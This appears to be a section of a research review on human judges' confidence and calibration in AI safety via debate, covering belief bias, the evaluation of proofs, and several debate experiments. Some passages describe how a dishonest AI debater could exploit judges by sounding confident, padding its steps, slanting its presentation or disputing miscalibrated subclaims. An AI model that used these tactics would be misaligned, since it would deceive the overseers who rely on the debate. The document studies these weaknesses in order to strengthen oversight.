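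In the debate about the drug, a judge can check whether half the patients left a trial by reading a page. A judge who has checked every fact can still misjudge whether it follows that the trial provides no evidence about the drug. Prover-estimator debate avoids some of these judgments by using a rule agreed in advance to turn the answers on subclaims into a verdict. Someone still has to accept the rule, for example that a majority of the studies is enough.

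Many steps in an argument are not strictly valid and don't need to be. For example, if a trial assigned patients at random, the two groups were probably, but not certainly, alike. For such steps, it is more useful to estimate how likely the conclusion is if the premises are true. Psychologists have mostly studied strict deduction, where logic determines the correct answer.

### Belief bias

People accept an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard gave people valid and invalid arguments, some with believable conclusions ("some addictive things are not cigarettes") and some with unbelievable ones ("some cigarettes are not addictive"). Quayle and Ball (1997), in *Subjective Confidence and the Belief Bias Effect in Syllogistic Reasoning*, give the overall shares that people accepted as valid:

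| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

If half the steps in a debate were valid and judges accepted steps at these rates, 56% of the accepted steps with believable conclusions would be valid, compared with 85% of those with unbelievable conclusions. A judge's acceptance of a step is therefore weak evidence that the step is valid when the judge already believed its conclusion.

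Trippas and colleagues reanalysed the individual answers of 993 people in 22 experiments and found little sign that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe, although the table suggests they do and most theories of belief bias predict it. By their estimates, a typical person who saw one valid and one invalid argument would rate the valid one higher about 73% of the time if both conclusions were believable, and about 75% if both were unbelievable. Believable conclusions mostly made people more willing to accept an argument, valid or not. A constant lean toward "yes" is less of a problem for debate than a loss of reasoning ability would be, because organisers could in principle correct for it if they knew how believable each judge found each conclusion.

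People's confidence barely drops when a believable conclusion makes them worse at spotting an invalid argument. Quayle and Ball had 60 psychology students judge whether arguments were valid and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. The students correctly rejected invalid arguments 68% of the time when the conclusion was unbelievable and 35% of the time when it was believable. Their average confidence was 4.05 for the unbelievable conclusions and 3.90 for the believable ones.

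Kosourikhina and Handley found a larger mismatch. They gave 94 students 64 short arguments, told them to assume the premises were true, and asked after each answer how confident they felt, on a slider from 0 to 100. The examples here are shortened:

| Type of argument | Example | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | If a bird is black, it's a raven. This bird is black, so it's a raven. | 82% | 76 |
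| Valid, unbelievable | If a cat is angry, it purrs. This cat is angry, so it purrs. | 56% | 69 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | If it meows, it's a dog. It's a dog, so it meows. | 51% | 66 |
| Invalid, believable | If it has a beak, it's a bird. It's a bird, so it has a beak. | 28% | 72 |

The table doesn't measure calibration exactly, because a rating of 72 on this slider is not a stated probability of 0.72. But accuracy varied by 54 percentage points across the four types, while confidence varied by only 10 points. Students were also second most confident about the type they got wrong most often.

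When a conclusion was believable, students who answered "no" were about 13 points less confident than those who answered "yes", whether or not the argument was valid. "No" was correct for the invalid arguments, so students who judged these correctly were less confident than those who got them wrong. If organisers weighted the answers to these invalid arguments by confidence, as UK AISI suggests testing, the correct share would fall from 28% to about 24%.

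Other experiments with syllogisms point to a reason. People were more confident in answers that most other participants gave. Confidence therefore rose with accuracy on problems that the majority got right, but on problems that the majority got wrong, the more confident answers were more often incorrect.

The students also made errors when prior beliefs couldn't help or mislead them. Kosourikhina and Handley gave them arguments about invented words, with seven seconds for each. The students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. They may have accepted a conclusion because its terms matched those in the premises, or may not have thought of a counterexample. People may also judge whether a conclusion is likely instead of whether it follows from the premises. Most birds have beaks, so "it's a bird" is good evidence for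 "it has a beak" even though the argument is invalid. This habit could be an advantage for a judge in a medical debate, provided the organisers know whether the judge is assessing likelihood or validity.

### The feeling of rightness

Valerie Thompson proposed that a quick answer comes with a feeling of rightness, a sense of how right the answer seems, which would explain why people stop thinking about a problem when they do. In a typical experiment, people give the first answer that comes to mind, often under a deadline, and rate the feeling. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) reviews the results. When the feeling is strong, people spend less time on the second look and change their answer less often than when it is weak.

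In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Most people could work this out, but "10 cents" comes to mind so easily that many never check it.

Ackerman and Thompson argue that people can't directly observe whether their reasoning is correct, so they infer it from cues such as speed. In an experiment they describe, people saw a problem followed by a proposed solution and judged whether the solution was correct. They said yes more often when the solution appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 100 or 250, whether or not it was right. Familiar content also raises confidence, though it can make logical reasoning worse by bringing in irrelevant knowledge.

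Such cues are useful when they happen to track difficulty. Problems that suggest two competing answers are harder, and people are less confident about them. *When fast logic meets slow belief* reports average confidence of 2.35 on a scale from 1 to 3 when logic and belief pointed to different answers, compared with 2.50 when they agreed. The difference is reliable but small, so a debate judge's hesitation would be only a weak sign of error.

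The correlation between confidence and accuracy depends on the task. In a chapter on reasoning, Ackerman and Thompson call it modest for simple problems and say it may be zero for challenging ones. Part of the evidence comes from two experiments in a 2006 paper that Thompson co-authored. People rated their confidence on each syllogism twice, after a quick answer and again after more thought. The correlations between confidence and accuracy were small or absent. The extra time raised confidence but hardly changed accuracy. People were also more confident when a conclusion was clearly believable or clearly unbelievable than when it was neutral, although they judged believable conclusions no more accurately than neutral ones.

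Giving judges more time may therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate. The evidence is mixed, however. Ackerman and Thompson also cite an experiment in which people solving logic problems on a computer were less overconfident without a time limit. On long tasks, people start by giving only answers they feel sure of, but as time passes they accept less certain ones, and some submit answers at 20% confidence even when they could reply "I don't know". A form that records only "valid" or "invalid" would not show this drop in confidence.

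### How mathematicians and students judge proofs

Syllogisms are two lines long, and most participants in the syllogism studies were students. Studies of written proofs are closer to debate because the arguments are longer and some of the readers are experts.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, so some of the disagreement probably came from different standards rather than oversights. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs*, found that mathematicians disagreed even about some short proofs.

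The mathematicians who rejected the calculus proof were more confident than those who accepted it, plausibly because a reader who rejects a proof can point to a particular gap, while a reader who accepts it has only failed to find one. If debate judges behave the same way, they will be most confident when a debater has shown them a specific flaw. That would help an honest critic who can find the flaw, but not one who faces an obfuscated argument.

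Mathematicians disagree about the validity of some kinds of proof more than others. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians to evaluate five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about proofs that used standard methods, but disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They regarded those two as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. An expert who can foresee such disagreement could give a useful probability that others will accept a step. But if there is no single standard of validity for the step, the expert's confidence that it is valid can't be scored for calibration, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

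*The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* found that mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether they were told a mathematician or an undergraduate had written them. The finding comes from interviews with nine mathematicians about six arguments, which is too few people to estimate the size of the effect. A judge who thinks of a debater as a brilliant mathematician might similarly forgive a gap in its argument.

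Students are much worse at judging whether a proof is valid. A summary of Inglis and Alcock's paper for a reading group at the University of British Columbia notes that novices in earlier research often did no better than chance. Some accept an argument for the converse of a theorem as a proof of the theorem. When Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of students and mathematicians reading arguments, the students spent a larger share of their time on surface features, which suggests that they paid less attention to the logical structure. Some students will also declare a proof valid while admitting that they are not sure they understand all of it, so their confidence is partly trust in whoever wrote it.

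### Explanations written by AI

Language models write fluent, orderly explanations for both right and wrong answers, so ease of reading is a poor guide to whether their reasoning is correct.

In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people read a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. With the model's ordinary explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. People's estimates moved closer to that confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

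This fits Ackerman and Thompson's suggestion that people treat the amount of information as a reason for confidence, whether or not it is useful. People often keep gathering facts after they have enough, even when the facts are worthless and they have to pay for them.

Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in whole answers, so their results may not apply to single steps. If they do, training would reward debaters for padding their steps. Organisers could limit the length of each step, though a short step can still be fluent and wrong. Rewriting explanations to express a model's actual uncertainty is less reliable in a debate, because a dishonest debater gains by sounding sure.

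In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label individual steps of AI-generated solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, with "neutral" for ambiguous steps. These labels show where a reader thinks a solution goes wrong, but they don't record how sure the reader was, so they can't be used to measure calibration.

High agreement between labellers doesn't show that their labels are correct, particularly when errors are rare. Suppose two labellers each mark 5% of steps as wrong at random. Their labels are worthless, but they will agree on about 90% of steps because both call most steps correct. The problem is visible if we count only the steps that at least one of them marks as wrong, since both will mark fewer than 3% of these.

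A better test would ask judges for a probability at each step and compare it with an independent check. Mathematics suits this because researchers can check proofs in Lean instead of relying on experts who disagree. Someone must first translate each written step into formal language and fill in whatever the author left out. A step that fails the check may be wrong or only incomplete, so researchers must decide in advance which of these the judges are estimating the probability of.

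### From steps to the whole argument

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities for the steps may not give a correct probability for the conclusion. Multiplying them, as in the earlier 20-step example, requires that the steps be independent. The rule that holds in general uses conditional probabilities:

Pr(all steps hold) = Pr(step 1) × Pr(step 2 | step 1) × Pr(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The debater in the stochastic protocol states conditional probabilities like these, but a judge who rates each step on its own does not. Suppose ten steps of an argument about the drug all use the same definition of recovery. There is a 10% chance that the definition is unsuitable, in which case all ten steps fail, and otherwise all ten hold. Each step has a probability of 0.9, and so does the whole argument, but multiplying the ten separate ratings gives 0.35. The conditional probabilities would be 0.9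 for the first step and 1 for each of the others, and their product is 0.9, which is correct.

The judge's errors can also depend on each other. If a debater's polished style makes every step look a little more convincing than it is, the errors all go in the same direction and do not average out over a long argument.

Unstated premises can be overlooked or counted twice. Suppose a debater argues that a trial assigned patients at random and that more of those who took the drug recovered, so the drug works. The judge gives 0.95 to each premise and 0.95 to the inference, for a product of 0.86. But the argument also assumes that the patients who left the trial were like those who stayed. If that assumption has an independent probability of 0.7 and the judge took it for granted, the product should be 0.60. If the judge noticed the assumption, they may already have lowered the inference to about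 0.67, and multiplying by 0.7 again would reduce the product to 0.42. To avoid both errors, organisers can have the debater state the assumption as a separate subclaim and tell the judge to rate the inference as if the assumption were true.

Steps also differ in how much the conclusion depends on them. Suppose the case for the drug needs random assignment and at least one of three separate measures of recovery, and each of the four has an independent probability of 0.8. The argument then holds with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 0.79, whereas multiplying all four probabilities would give 0.41. Raising the probability of random assignment to 0.9 would increase the argument's probability to 0.89, while raising one measure of recovery to 0.9 would leave it at about 0.80. A judge with limited time should therefore spend it on random assignment. Averaging the judge's confidence over the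 four steps would give them all equal weight.

A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. Suppose an argument that a drug works has a 0.6 probability of holding, and half of similar drugs work when such an argument fails. The drug then works with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Belief bias distorts this calculation by counting the judge's earlier opinion twice. Suppose the premises are certain, the inference has a 0.5 chance of being valid, and the conclusion would have a probability of 0.8 without the inference. The correct result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the judge gives the inference 0.9 because the conclusion is believable, the result rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. Organisers could reduce the effect by rewriting the step in neutral terms, so that the judge sees only its form. But Kosourikhina and Handley's students accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments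 about invented words, so neutral wording would remove the influence of belief but leave many of the errors.

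## What debate experiments show about judges' confidence

Since 2023, several research groups have had people judge real debates and say how sure they were of their verdicts, which gives more direct evidence than quizzes and logic problems. Most of these studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Judges were generally more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. They were still overconfident when they felt most sure.

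### Questions about unread stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge short, certified quotations. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

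The judge stated a probability for each answer before the debate and again at every turn, then either stopped or paid a small penalty for another round. The judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

This is a form of the logarithmic score in which higher is better. The screen showed judges what they would score if each answer turned out to be right, and everyone learned the correct answer after the debate. Pay didn't depend on the score, but a leaderboard ranked judges by their average score.

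Judges started out nearly undecided, with a first probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. They ended up right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues describe the judges as relatively well calibrated on debates overall, but overconfident when they gave high probabilities.

Overconfidence did extra harm in this experiment because the judge decided when to stop. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.9, learning the truth for certain would raise the expected score by 0.47, so another round may be worth the 0.05 penalty. At 0.995, learning the truth would add only 0.045, so the judge should stop. An overconfident judge may therefore stop before hearing the reply that would have exposed a mistake. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides.

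Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters on questions from the same collection. For each argument, the model wrote up to 16 drafts, and a scoring model picked the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, not their accuracy.

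These judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Their confidence ratings were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict below a given level of confidence, debate was more accurate than consultancy whatever threshold they chose.

### Judges with prior beliefs about COVID-19

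Judges may already have firm opinions about a drug or a vaccine, unlike a story they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether specific claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and then answered again.

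The study covered 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The last row of this table is calculated from the accuracy figures. It gives the Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) that judges would have had if their confidence in every answer had equaled the share they got right.

| | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
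| Brier score | 0.266 | 0.335 | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Brier score with uniform confidence | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.233 | 0.210 |

Before debate or consultancy, the judges scored worse than 0.25, the score they would have got by answering 50% every time. They scored slightly better than 0.25 after debate and much worse than 0.25 after consultancy.

The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues use to measure calibration, also improves when people get more answers right. With debate, the score improved by 0.041, of which about 0.023 came from higher accuracy and 0.018 from confidence that fitted the answers better. With consultancy, the score worsened but accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the deterioration came from misplaced confidence.

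Even after debate, the judges would have scored better with uniform confidence. Their ratings may have helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but miscalibration hurt their scores more than this helped. Judges were overconfident after both procedures, especially when they gave ratings above 80.

When judges started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of them still had the right answer at the end. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the conversation, confidence rose by an average of 20 points with an adviser. It still rose by 10 points with a debate, where judges also heard the other side.

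### One debate per judge

The largest of these confidence studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 participants. Each person chose between two statements about a technology most people know little about. In one pair, the choice was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and then lost interest. Participants rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"), read an AI debate of three short rounds or questioned an AI adviser, and answered again. Some then discussed the question in an online chat, either with other people or with two AI models that took opposite sides.

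| | Correct, before | Correct, at the end | Confidence, before | Confidence, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52% | 62% | 56 | 71 |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 50% | 57% | 63 | 76 |

Consultancy raised judges' confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate. Debate raised their confidence by 10 points and their accuracy by 16, from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy gain is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 judges in this group, their final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing.

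Discussion raised judges' confidence without clearly improving their accuracy. Judges who talked to other people were right 63% of the time after the debate and 62% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among judges who talked to AI models, average confidence rose from 71 to 76. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, but that gain could have been due to chance.

Judges who were wrong about the general topic before a debate were much less accurate after it, but slightly more confident. Carro and colleagues first asked judges about each topic in general, such as whether anyone had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. Judges who got this right were right about the specific statement 70% of the time after the debate, with an average confidence of 66. Judges who got it wrong were right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 70. Giving more weight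 to the more confident group would therefore have favoured the group that was usually wrong.

### Discarding uncertain verdicts and combining judges

Confidence was more useful for comparing individual judgments. In a pooled sample from the debate and deliberation experiments, 61.3% of judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and only 27.6% of all the judgments met it. About 56% of the judgments below 85 were correct.

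This is direct evidence for UK AISI's suggestion that training should give less weight to a judge's less confident choices. But the ratings can't be read directly as probabilities. If a rating of 85 meant a probability of 0.85, at least 85% of the judgments above the threshold should have been correct, but only 75% were. However, fewer than a hundred judgments can have passed the threshold, so the 75% has a margin of error of at least about nine points in each direction.

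Discarding verdicts below a confidence threshold of 85 would also require organisers to collect about 3.6 judgments for every one they kept. A high confidence rating may partly reflect an easy debate rather than a good judge, so organisers who kept only confident verdicts might train AI systems mostly on questions that people find easy, even though the reason for using debate is to handle difficult ones.

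Voting keeps every judge's answer. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from judges who had read the same debate, and compared two ways of combining their answers:

| | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting was the most accurate method tried with several human judges. It produced the correct verdict in 47 of 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, but it was already two groups ahead before anyone had read a debate. The results therefore give little reason to prefer one method over the other.

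Weighting votes in proportion to confidence can't often change the majority result in a group of three. It does so only when one judge is more confident than the other two combined, for example when a judge at 90 disagrees with judges at 40 and 45. Most judges gave ratings too high for this to happen; the average after the debate was about 68.

Majority votes of three judges were also barely more accurate than the individual judgments in the pooled sample (62.5% against 61.3%), though the two samples may not have contained exactly the same people. Judges who read the same misleading argument may well make the same mistake, which voting can't correct.

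### Why the results differ

Judges were about nine or ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in each of these studies, but their overall accuracy varied widely:

| | Subject | What judges stated | Correct, consultancy | Correct, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Unread stories | Probabilities, with a score | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Unread stories | Confidence | 78% | 88% |
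| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | Confidence, 0 to 100 | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar technology | Confidence, 0 to 100 | 49% | 58% |

The subject probably explains much of this. The answer to a question about a story is in the text, and the debaters could quote passages the judge knew were genuine. The researchers also chose questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly, so convincing evidence always existed. On COVID-19, judges had to weigh sources against what they already believed. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no text to quote, so judges had to decide which of two confident accounts to trust.

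Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them. If one of those statements is actually false, a judge who correctly and confidently rejects it will look overconfident.

The confidence scale makes the figures harder to compare. When one of two answers must be right, a guess has a probability of 0.5, but on a scale that starts at "not at all confident", someone who is guessing may reasonably write 20. If an analyst reads this as a probability of 0.2, the guesser's expected Brier score is 0.34 instead of 0.25. Some of Rahman and colleagues' judges gave initial ratings below 40, so part of their poor Brier scores may come from the scale. Low ratings from people who are guessing also lower average confidence, which can hide overconfidence in the rest of the group.

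Practice may also have contributed. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the right answer after every debate, and their scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities. Carro and colleagues' participants judged only one debate each, so they had no chance to learn from mistakes. One judgment per person is also too few to measure any individual's calibration.

In all four studies, the side a judge heard from was no more likely to be right than wrong. People know that an AI system in ordinary use is right more often than that. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants gave a probability, saw an answer and explanation from a version of GPT-4, researched the question online and gave a new probability. The research made them more confident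 in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. Half of them also received research guidance from the same model, but the guidance did not help overall.

A debate judge who can guess which side the AI system really favours might defer to it in the same way, although this was not a test of debate. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues did show half of them one AI-written argument for each answer. Those people were right 73% of the time, which was not distinguishable from the AI model's 75% on its own.

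The way debaters present their case can also mislead judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that slanting one side's presentation moved verdicts toward that side on average, although the evidence was the same.

### Confidence in verdicts and in subclaims

All of these studies asked people how sure they were of a final answer, not of the subclaims behind it. The review of debate research by Carro and colleagues describes no experiment that asked people about subclaims. This gap is serious because people in the protocols described earlier judge a single subclaim or step, never the whole debate.

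A judge can be perfectly calibrated on verdicts and badly wrong about subclaims. Suppose a drug trial is sound only if the drug was assigned at random and enough patients stayed to the end. In trials of this kind, the first condition always holds and the second holds 70% of the time. A judge reverses these probabilities, giving 0.7 to the first and 1.0 to the second. The product is still 0.7, the correct probability that the trial is sound, so an experiment that recorded only verdicts would not reveal the error. But if this judge acted as the estimator in prover-estimator debate, the prover could gain 0.3 on average by disputing either subclaim.

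A judge might correctly assign a probability of 0.9 to each of five independent subclaims, then assign 0.85 to a conclusion that requires all five to be true and has a probability of only 0.59. That judge would look overconfident in a study of verdicts but could be reliable in a protocol where judges assess one subclaim at a time.

In all of these studies except Rahman and colleagues', people chose between two rival answers, which keeps some errors from appearing. For example, Friedman's officials tended to believe whatever statement they were given, but a judge who must pick one of two answers can't accept both. A judge who reads a single subclaim could still make this error.

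The debates were also simpler than those the protocols are meant for. Carro and colleagues note that their questions were hard because of their specialised content and did not require long chains of reasoning. None of the AI debaters had been trained to win debates before human judges, so they had not learned which subclaims people tend to get wrong.

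## Expertise, feedback and training

Most judges in the debate experiments had no special knowledge of the subject and little practice in stating probabilities. Organisers could recruit experts instead, or train the judges they have. Subject knowledge makes people more accurate but often doesn't improve their calibration. Feedback on calibration works quickly, but much of the gain may come from people learning to state lower confidence, which helps only if they were overconfident.

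### Knowing more and knowing how much one knows

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked whether people who know more are also better at judging how much they know. In one experiment, people decided whether samples of handwriting were American or European. Those who first studied labelled samples got 71% right, while those who did not got 51%, about the same as guessing. The group that studied the samples was also better calibrated.

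Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that this group had become better at judging its own certainty. The rise in correct answers could have improved calibration by itself, because of the hard-easy effect. If so, more knowledge improves calibration only up to a point, and beyond about 80% correct it tends to make people underconfident.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, separated the effects of knowledge and feedback. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then heard a half-hour lecture on art history. Another group received calibration feedback, which consisted of a graph of each student's results and a few minutes of advice, mainly about avoiding extreme probabilities. A third group did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides.

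| | Lecture | Calibration feedback | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides, share correct | 57% → 71% | 56% → 58% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides, overconfidence | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.19 → 0.17 |
| Easy slides, share correct | 74% → 81% | 73% → 75% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides, overconfidence | 0.04 → 0.11 | 0.04 → −0.02 | 0.05 → 0.02 |

The lecture made students more accurate, but their confidence rose at least as much. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecturer presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students thought they had learned more than they had. Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence without helping students tell the periods apart.

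Knowledge still helped more than calibration feedback overall. On the hard slides, the lecture improved the average Brier score from 0.287 to 0.233, while feedback improved it from 0.293 to 0.259. Stone and Opel recommend giving people both.

More information can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students a patient's case history in four parts and asked the same questions after each part. Their average confidence rose from about 33% to 53%, but they never got more than 30% of the answers right. A debate judge may likewise become more confident, but no more accurate, after reading more rounds of argument.

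### Well-calibrated and badly calibrated professions

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good calibration. The US National Weather Service has published rain probabilities nationwide since 1965, and its forecasters soon find out whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, tested forecasters in Denver on temperature probabilities, which were less familiar to them because the agency's ordinary temperature forecasts carried none. Two of them gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the day's high or low temperature. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time, and the 75% ranges contained it 73% of the time. Both shortfalls could easily be due to chance.

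Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, collected 771 sets of forecasts from fourteen forecasters in St. Louis. The forecasters' probabilities of rain at particular gauges were reliable, but their probabilities of rain at one or more of twenty gauges in the area were considerably too low. In their daily work they checked their forecasts against a single official gauge, so they had little chance to learn how often it rained at one or more of the twenty.

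A debate judge who is well calibrated on individual steps could similarly underestimate the chance that at least one of twenty is wrong.

Expert bridge players are also well calibrated. In 1987, Gideon Keren asked tournament players to estimate the chance that a side would win as many tricks as it had promised. Experts' estimates closely matched the results, while amateurs were overconfident.

Doctors did much worse in a study that Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published in 1981. The doctors estimated the probability of pneumonia in more than 1,500 patients with coughs. When they put it at nearly 90%, fewer than a quarter of the patients had the disease. Few people with a cough have pneumonia, so a doctor who considers only how well the symptoms fit will overestimate the probability.

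Philip Tetlock found that the 284 political experts in his study predicted events in their own field barely better than experts from other fields did.

David Mandel and Alan Barnes analyzed more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident, according to Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. The underconfidence was greatest where analysts were probably under the most pressure to answer for mistakes.

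The usual explanation for these differences is that people become well calibrated when they make many similar judgments and soon get clear results.

| | Judgment | When they learn the result | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Rain at a gauge | Within a day or two | Good |
| Weather forecasters | Rain somewhere in an area | Not routinely | Too low |
| Expert bridge players | Whether a side wins its promised tricks | Within minutes | Good |
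| Doctors | Pneumonia | Soon, if they order an X-ray | Far too high |
| Political experts | Political and economic events | Often after years | Overconfident |
| Canadian analysts | International events | Late, if at all | Underconfident |

The explanation fits the weather forecasters and bridge players well but is incomplete for the doctors. A doctor who suspects pneumonia can order an X-ray and see the result quickly, but doctors don't usually write down a probability first, so they have no record to compare with the results. The explanation also doesn't predict whether people with poor feedback will be overconfident or underconfident. Kelly and Mandel suggest that intelligence analysts may understate their certainty to avoid blame.

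These professions also differ in ways unrelated to feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, can start from guidance forecasts. Randomized experiments show the effect of feedback more clearly.

### Comparing kinds of feedback

With outcome feedback, people learn whether each answer was right. With calibration feedback, they learn how often they were right at each level of confidence. Feedback on reasoning covers how they reached an answer, such as whether they considered reasons it might be wrong.

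Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, an experimenter spent five to ten minutes discussing each person's calibration curve and scores with them. The experimenters never revealed the answers to individual questions, so people could learn only about their use of probabilities. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had similar results.

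Such fast learning suggests that people made a simple adjustment to their numbers, as Koriat and colleagues pointed out. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) similarly suspected that the few methods that had reduced overconfidence may have shown people which way to change their answers without giving them a better sense of how much they knew.

Outcome feedback can lower or raise people's confidence. In 1987, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave students five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Students who then saw the correct answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the other students were overconfident. In a 1997 experiment with a vocabulary test, outcome feedback made people more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that outcome feedback improves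 calibration when it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing.

The evidence does not clearly favour one type of feedback. Kelly and Mandel cite a 2012 experiment in which outcome feedback alone worked as well as outcome and calibration feedback together. They also cite research in which outcome feedback contributed to overconfidence through hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew the answer all along.

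Telling people how well they separate true statements from false ones, known as their resolution, does not seem to improve it. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 football forecasts in each of four sessions. Calibration feedback improved their calibration, mostly by reducing overconfidence. Resolution feedback, which doesn't tell forecasters which team will win, did not improve any aspect of their performance.

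Feedback on reasoning, which asks people to reflect on their thinking, improved calibration in some of the studies that Kelly and Mandel review but not in others. One study found an improvement when it combined such training with calibration feedback.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast world events, randomly assigned some forecasters to reasoning training that took less than an hour. The training covered how to use base rates, revise a forecast when new evidence arrives and combine independent estimates. It also explained the difference between calibration and resolution.

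Trained forecasters did better in all four years of the tournament, as Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report. Their average Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters. In the second year, for example, the trained group scored 0.34 and the untrained group 0.39. (This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% gives a score of 0.50.)

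Experience alone did not significantly improve scores. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had already taken part for a year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. They had some feedback, since they could see their scores and rankings. But it was much weaker than the feedback a bridge player gets, because the tournament had only 100 to 150 varied questions a year and some took months to resolve.

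In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked each written explanation with the principles from their training that it used. Forecasts that used comparison classes, records of how often similar events had happened, were the most accurate. For study 17 in the drug example, a comparison class would be other small trials funded by a manufacturer. This is only a correlation, because forecasters chose when to use each principle. Forecasts marked "post-mortem analysis" scored worst, probably because people mostly write post-mortems after a bad forecast.

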